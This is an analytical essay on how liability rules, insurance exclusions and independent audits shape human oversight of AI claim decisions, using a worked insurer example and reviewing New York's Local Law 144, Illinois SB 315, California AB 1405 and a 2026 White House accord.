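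Many software contracts give the deployer much less protection than that. If the provider limits its liability to a year's fees of £400,000, and the misread clause does £300,000 of harm a day, the limit runs out on the second day. A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on other firms' models as a "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers. Individual customers usually cannot negotiate. For example, ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent.

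Liability insurance has the same effect on incentives as an indemnity. If it covers 80% of each loss at a fixed premium, the insured company has little reason to pay for reviews. Underwriters can prevent this by charging less to companies whose reviewers catch more seeded errors, or by refusing to cover companies that don't test their reviewers this way. They can also make the company bear the first part of each loss. For the claims insurer, any amount above £714 per error would make it worthwhile to review the riskiest tenth.

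Some underwriters have chosen to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which covers nearly any use of AI. Under wording that broad, human review might not restore cover, since a claim could still arise from an AI recommendation that the reviewer approved.

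Insurers make such exclusions partly because a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, whereas ordinary insurance relies on most customers not claiming at the same time. Some specialist cover is available. For example, the start-up Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A company that wants such cover has to measure its system's performance, but won't necessarily learn how good its reviewers are.

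An insurance exclusion makes a large company bear its own losses, which may lead it to buy more review. If the company is small, though, it may have no money to pay its victims. Under the Italian decree, a company has 30 days to tell a prospective claimant whether it has liability insurance, and the claimant can sue the insurer directly, but only for what the policy covers.

### Does strict liability buy better oversight?

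If courts had perfect information, strict liability and negligence would lead to the same reviews. Under either rule, the insurer would review only the riskiest tenth of claims. The results differ when a court cannot tell a good review from a bad one.

Suppose again that a 20-second review catches 5% of errors and a six-minute review catches 60%. The table shows what the insurer would pay each day, including for the reviews, if every wronged customer made a claim. In the last column, the court treats any human review of the riskiest tenth as reasonable care. Without any review, the court makes the insurer compensate the 14 customers wronged in that tenth.

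| Review of the riskiest tenth | Errors that take effect | Insurer's cost under strict liability | Insurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | £60,000 | £42,000 |
| 20 seconds | 19.3 | £58,233 | £333 |
| Six minutes | 11.6 | £40,800 | £6,000 |

Under negligence, the insurer does best by hiring reviewers to protect itself from liability. Under strict liability, hiring them gives no such protection, and the six-minute review is the cheapest choice. This is a strong argument for strict liability wherever the quality of review is hard to prove, but it is much weaker if courts can see detection rates. A court that knew the 20-second reviewers caught only 5% of errors could hold the insurer liable for the other 13.3 in that tenth. This would raise the insurer's cost to about £40,200 a day and make the six-minute review cheapest under both rules. Disclosure of oversight records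 may therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

Strict liability also gives the insurer a reason to improve the system. Under negligence, an insurer that does the six-minute reviews pays nothing for the 11.6 errors that remain, and its customers bear £34,800 a day. If a better system would halve those errors for £10,000 a day, the insurer would gain by buying it only under strict liability. A court could in theory find the insurer negligent for not buying the better system, but judges are less likely to examine that choice than a missing review.

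Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes two older reasons for strict liability. Makers can spread losses across their customers or insure against them, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong inside a company. Both reasons seem to apply to AI, except that the 2026 exclusions make AI harder to insure.

Strict liability does little to influence firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company has £100,000 and uses an agent with a 1% chance each year of doing £5 million of harm. The expected harm is £50,000 a year, but the company can lose at most £100,000, so its expected loss is only £1,000 a year. A check that costs £800 a year and prevents 60% of such accidents would save the public £30,000 a year but save a strictly liable company only £600, so the company wouldn't buy it. Negligence works slightly better,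 because a company that does the check escapes liability altogether and saves the full £1,000. If the check cost £2,000 a year, the company wouldn't buy it under either rule.

Compulsory insurance could solve this if underwriters charge less for companies with good oversight. The company's premium would be about £50,000 without the check and £20,000 with it, plus the underwriter's costs. Some companies could not afford that, which is right if their agents earn less than the cost of the harm they can be expected to do. But underwriters may also overcharge for new systems because they have no record of past losses, and then useful and fairly safe agents would become unaffordable too.

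Large companies can create the same problem on purpose. In English law, a company is generally liable for its employees but not for independent contractors, so it could pay an outside firm with few assets to approve AI decisions and accept liability for mistakes. This would not free the claims insurer from its contracts with customers, but it might protect a company that harms people it has no contract with. A non-delegable duty, or strict liability for the deployer, would defeat the arrangement.

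Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers disagree about how liability affects innovation, and both have money at stake. In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). That effect depends on holding people and machines to the same standard. If a hospital paid for every error its AI made but only for its doctors' careless ones, it might keep using doctors even where the AI made half as many errors. Strict liability for AI alone can therefore lead to some deaths as well as prevent others.

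Liability can also make companies reluctant to look for their own mistakes. Suppose an insurer owes £3,000 to each wronged customer who claims, but expects only one in five to do so. Its expected payment for each error is £600. If a random check finds the error and the insurer has to tell the customer, the expected payment rises to £3,000. A regulator could require the checks, or courts could reduce penalties for errors that a company finds and corrects itself, while still awarding the customer full compensation.

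Strict liability for deployers looks better than negligence where errors can do severe harm, the deployer can pay damages or must insure, and outsiders can't easily judge its reviews. This conclusion rests on theory, because there is little evidence on how liability rules change spending on AI review. For ordinary insurance claims, a new liability rule may matter less than finding the customers who don't complain because they don't know the insurer already owes them money under their policies.

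## What audits can establish and who answers for them

An auditor who reopens a random sample of refused claims can find some customers who were wrongly refused and estimate how many more there are. But the term "AI audit" covers several kinds of work, and an insurer can pass some audits without anyone opening a customer's file.

### Four things to audit

| What the auditor examines | Evidence the auditor needs | A failure at the insurer that the audit would miss |
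|---|---|---|
| The process | Written rules, approvals, training records and logs of who did what | Staff ran the required trial before an update, but none of the trial claims involved the clause that the update misread |
| The system | Access to the system, its version and settings, and test cases with known answers | The system passes its tests, but live claims reach it with the photographs missing |
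| The outcomes | A random sample of finished decisions, with enough in each file to work out the right answer | The system refused claims correctly for a bad reason, which will lead to wrong refusals later |
| The reviewers | Results of seeded errors and blind second reviews, review times, and the screens that reviewers use | The system makes errors in claims that never reach a reviewer |

A process audit is usually the cheapest, because the auditor doesn't have to decide any claims. It would quickly show that the operations director skipped the trial in the burst-pipe case. But a company can pass a process audit by following a poor procedure perfectly. An insurer that can afford only one audit should probably audit outcomes, because they are closest to what customers care about and can reveal errors from any cause. The other three audits help explain those errors.

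### What a clean sample proves

People at the insurer review only a few of the 9,000 low-risk claims each day, chosen at random. Suppose an auditor draws n of these claims at random from the past year and spends half an hour deciding each one afresh, which we assume is enough to find every error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−p·n). That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

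| Claims in the sample | Upper limit on the error rate if the auditor finds no errors | Chance of finding no errors if the true rate is 0.067% | Cost at £60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 82% | £9,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 55% | £27,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13% | £90,000 |

The low-risk claims contain six errors a day, a rate of 0.067%. Although this is well below 0.1%, an auditor who samples 3,000 of these claims will find two errors on average, and will find none only about 13% of the time. An auditor who finds two can still conclude that the rate is below about 0.21%. That is under the insurer's break-even rate of one error in 300 (about 0.33%), so the insurer has good reason to keep leaving these claims to the system.

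If claims passed an audit only when the auditor found nothing wrong, these claims would fail 87% of the time. This rule would also encourage the insurer to buy the smallest sample, which is the most likely to pass but provides the least evidence.

The auditor would need about 50,000 claims to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.1%. Deciding them would take 25,000 hours and cost £1.5 million. The insurer already has staff decide 100 random claims a day without AI. About 90 of these are low-risk, so it collects 50,000 low-risk claims in about a year and a half. An auditor could use these decisions after confirming that the insurer picked the claims at random and redoing a few hundred of the decisions.

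The sample of 3,000 costs less than two days of full review, which covers all 9,000 claims and costs £54,000 a day. But full review would stop 3.6 errors a day, while an audit stops none until somebody acts on it. A yearly sample is also likely to miss a short-lived fault. Suppose the update that misreads 100 low-risk claims a day runs for three days before the provider corrects it. The fault does £900,000 of harm, and there is about a three in four chance that the auditor's 3,000 claims include none of the 300 affected. The insurer's own daily random checks have a better than 80% chance of catching the fault within those three days.

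Auditors can learn almost nothing about rare catastrophes from random samples. Even if a million claims pass without a £30 million loss, the chance of such a loss could still be one in a million per claim. A clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with a rate of nearly one in 1,000, which would make the expected loss almost £30,000 a decision. The sample might also miss the conditions that lead to disaster, such as a storm in the same week as a faulty update. Auditors can learn more by trying to cause the failure. They could submit a payment above the cap, hide a false instruction in a claimant's document, or ask the duty manager without warning to stop all refusals.

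A sample of decisions also describes only the version of the system that made them. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), who work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn in *AI Assurance* that companies that host AI models sometimes change them without notice. The changed model may be slightly wrong in a great many cases without producing an error message. They recommend running a fixed set of test cases at least daily and after every change of model.

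### Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

When an auditor finds a wrong refusal, the insurer needs to know why it happened. Badagi and colleagues list four things that an organisation should be able to retrieve for any AI output:

- the version and settings of the model
- the instructions it received, including any details that the software inserted at the time
- the documents it retrieved, with their sources
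- the most recent test results for those instructions.

If a person reviewed the decision, the auditor also needs the evidence of review that the ownership record requires the insurer to keep, and a copy of what the reviewer's screen showed. In the burst-pipe case, that copy would show that the reviewer was not at fault.

Running a claim through the system again is a poor way to find out how it was first decided. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so it might approve a claim it first denied. The provider may also have replaced the model. Piernot and Jankov add that even an unchanged model can behave differently as the data and software around it change.

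The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. For example, the insurer may set the payment cap, the provider may write the instructions, and a third company may run the model. In New York, most employers that use automated hiring tools lease them. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the parts of the vendor's software and the training data that an audit needs.

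The insurer still owes the family an explanation, whatever its provider is willing to disclose. It should secure access to the records by contract and keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives. If the provider wants to protect trade secrets, an auditor could inspect the records in confidence and tell the insurer whether the provider's explanation is true. If the provider refuses this too, the insurer shouldn't use the system for decisions it may have to justify in detail, such as refusals of emergency accommodation.

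An auditor who can't get some of the records should report that. Suppose the files for 100 of the 3,000 sampled claims are missing, and the auditor finds no errors in the other 2,900. Reporting only those 2,900 would be truthful and would sound almost as good as a full clean sample, but if all 100 missing decisions were wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 3.3%. Files may also be missing for a reason connected with the errors, for example because they come from an old computer system that the AI reads badly.

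### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

The company under audit normally chooses the auditor, agrees the scope, pays the fee and decides which files to hand over. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the safeguards it is judging. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties beforehand, use defined criteria and accept independent checks of their work. She says auditors built such standards over decades in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, and that AI needs clearer ones. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the conflict she describes affects any auditor whose client can replace it.

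Suppose the insurer's auditor earns £90,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years. A critical report puts £450,000 of fees at risk. A wrongly favourable report could lead to a claim for damages, but if the contract caps the auditor's liability at one year's fee and there is a 10% chance that anyone proves carelessness, the expected cost is only £9,000. The auditor's reputation also matters, but it suffers only if outsiders find out that the report was wrong.

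The insurer's customers would seldom add much to that bill, because the auditor's contract is with the insurer, and a family that never read the report would struggle to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

Making auditors pay for every error they miss would be unfair, because a sample of 300 claims can easily miss rare errors. But they could fairly be held liable for claiming more than their evidence supports. Suppose an auditor finds no errors in 300 random low-risk claims and reports that the error rate for such claims is probably below 1%. The auditor has done nothing wrong if the true rate is 0.5%, but it would be careless to report from the same evidence that the system is accurate.

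The insurer can remove some of the pressure on the auditor. The board, rather than the head of claims, should choose the auditor, and could appoint one for a fixed four-year term with no early termination or renewal. The auditor would then not lose any work from this insurer by giving a bad report, though the report might put off other clients. The auditor should also draw the sample directly from the claims database, so that nobody in the claims department can choose the files.

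### Bias audits in New York City

The longest record of mandatory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit of the tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though this is a rule of thumb. The city sets no minimum ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, the law does not require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it.

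In the law's first months, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been within the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two that use the same tool may have different duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

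The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. An employer can therefore cite its human reviewers as a reason not to audit the tool. If those reviewers approve almost everything they see, neither the review nor an audit protects the applicant.

Employers may also have commissioned audits and kept them private. A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. The law gives employers no protection against that. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

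Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies had applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

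Many of the audits were weak even by their own standard. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools' ratios could often fall below the 0.8 threshold once these applicants were counted. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also rejects all 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 42/120 and the ratio would fall to 0.7.

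For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the ratio between the shares of each group that score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If half the women and half the men score above the median, the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But nearly everyone in the top tenth could still be a man, and an employer that interviews only that tenth would then interview almost no women.

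The rules also leave basic choices to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't settle whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone would not show whether recruiters add or remove bias afterwards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a broader audit for this law, which would also cover how the organisation governs the tool and assesses its risks.

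In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so employers that ignored the law completely were among the hardest to catch.

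The law created a market for auditors and made some information public. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the recruiters who replaced the tools may have been more biased or less. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Its record is good evidence that an audit duty fails when companies decide whether it applies to them and can hide the results with few consequences, but weaker evidence against well-designed, enforced audits.

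### Newer rules and pledges

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), uses numerical thresholds to avoid New York's problem of scope. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

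Such a developer must pay for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit must also cover the developer's internal controls and that the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety.

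The law addresses some conflicts of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it may be able to replace one whose report it dislikes.

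SB 315 mainly requires a process audit, in which the auditor checks whether a developer complied with the framework it wrote for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer that promised little and kept its promises could get a better report than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, but few exist for the safety of advanced AI.

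Neither California nor New York requires independent audits in its frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But in September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. He also signed Senate Bill 813, which covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

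The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters summarises, which predates the signing, allows a state agency to investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. An auditor who could lose the right to work has a stronger reason to be honest than one who risks only a year's fee. But the registry doesn't oblige any company to hire an auditor. An earlier analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) describes the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under any state law, so its importance will depend on whether California requires such audits.

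The federal government has relied on a pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers, under which companies will put controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work and make sure problems are fixed.

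The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a control that was too weak to begin with could still pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

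Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and follow its models as they develop. They would go further than a yearly visit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to the idea. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

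An embedded evaluator could see a failed test on the day it happens, before anyone decides whether to include it in a report. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may come to sympathise with them, and they depend on the company for daily access. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine, speak to the board and publish their findings without the company's consent.

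| Rule or pledge | Whom it binds | What it binds them to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | New York City employers that rely heavily on certain hiring tools | Get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants | What to do about a bad result |
| SB 315 | Developers of the largest AI models, by law from 2028 | Pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access | Whether a developer's own safety framework is strict enough |
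| AB 1405 | Registered AI auditors in California | Meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity | Whether any company has to hire them |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Use internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Who counts as independent and what the auditor must test |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | What the evaluators may see and publish |

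Of these, only Local Law 144 makes a deployer such as the insurer audit its decisions, and it covers only hiring. The EU requires annual independent audits of online platforms with more than 45 million EU users. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the EU AI Act's duties as mostly self-regulatory.

### Should a clean audit reduce the deployer's liability?

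An organisation that pays for an audit may want some legal protection in return, and there is a reasonable case for it. The employers in New York had to publish evidence that others could use to sue them, and very few published anything. Liability discourages companies from looking for their own errors, and reducing liability for those that look would weaken this effect. A careful audit is also evidence of care, at least if the insurer acted on the results.

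The argument against letting a clean audit end an insurer's liability is that the audit can be cheap and prove very little. Suppose one clean sample of 300 low-risk claims freed the insurer from liability for errors in all low-risk claims. The audit would cost £9,000, while the errors do £18,000 of harm every day. If every wronged customer would otherwise have claimed compensation, the insurer would recover the cost of the audit in half a day and have no further reason to reduce the errors.

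An insurer could also commission several audits and disclose only the best. If the error rate is one in 300, a random sample of 300 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. With three such audits, the insurer would have a 75% chance of getting at least one clean report. Courts that relied on that report would repeat the mistake of treating any human review as reasonable care.

The customer's position is even stronger, because an audit of other people's claims doesn't cancel what the insurer owes a family under its policy. The family also had no say in choosing the auditor or the sample. If the audit reduced their compensation, they would lose money because the insurer had handled other people's claims well.

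A good audit should be treated like a company finding and correcting its own error. It could count in the insurer's favour when a court decides whether the insurer was careless or when a regulator sets a penalty, but it should not reduce the customer's compensation.

To get this credit, the insurer should have to disclose every audit it commissioned, including those it stopped early. The audit should also cover the kind of decision that went wrong, made by the same version of the system. For example, finding no errors in a sample of bicycle claims from the spring would not be a defence for refusing a family emergency accommodation in the autumn.
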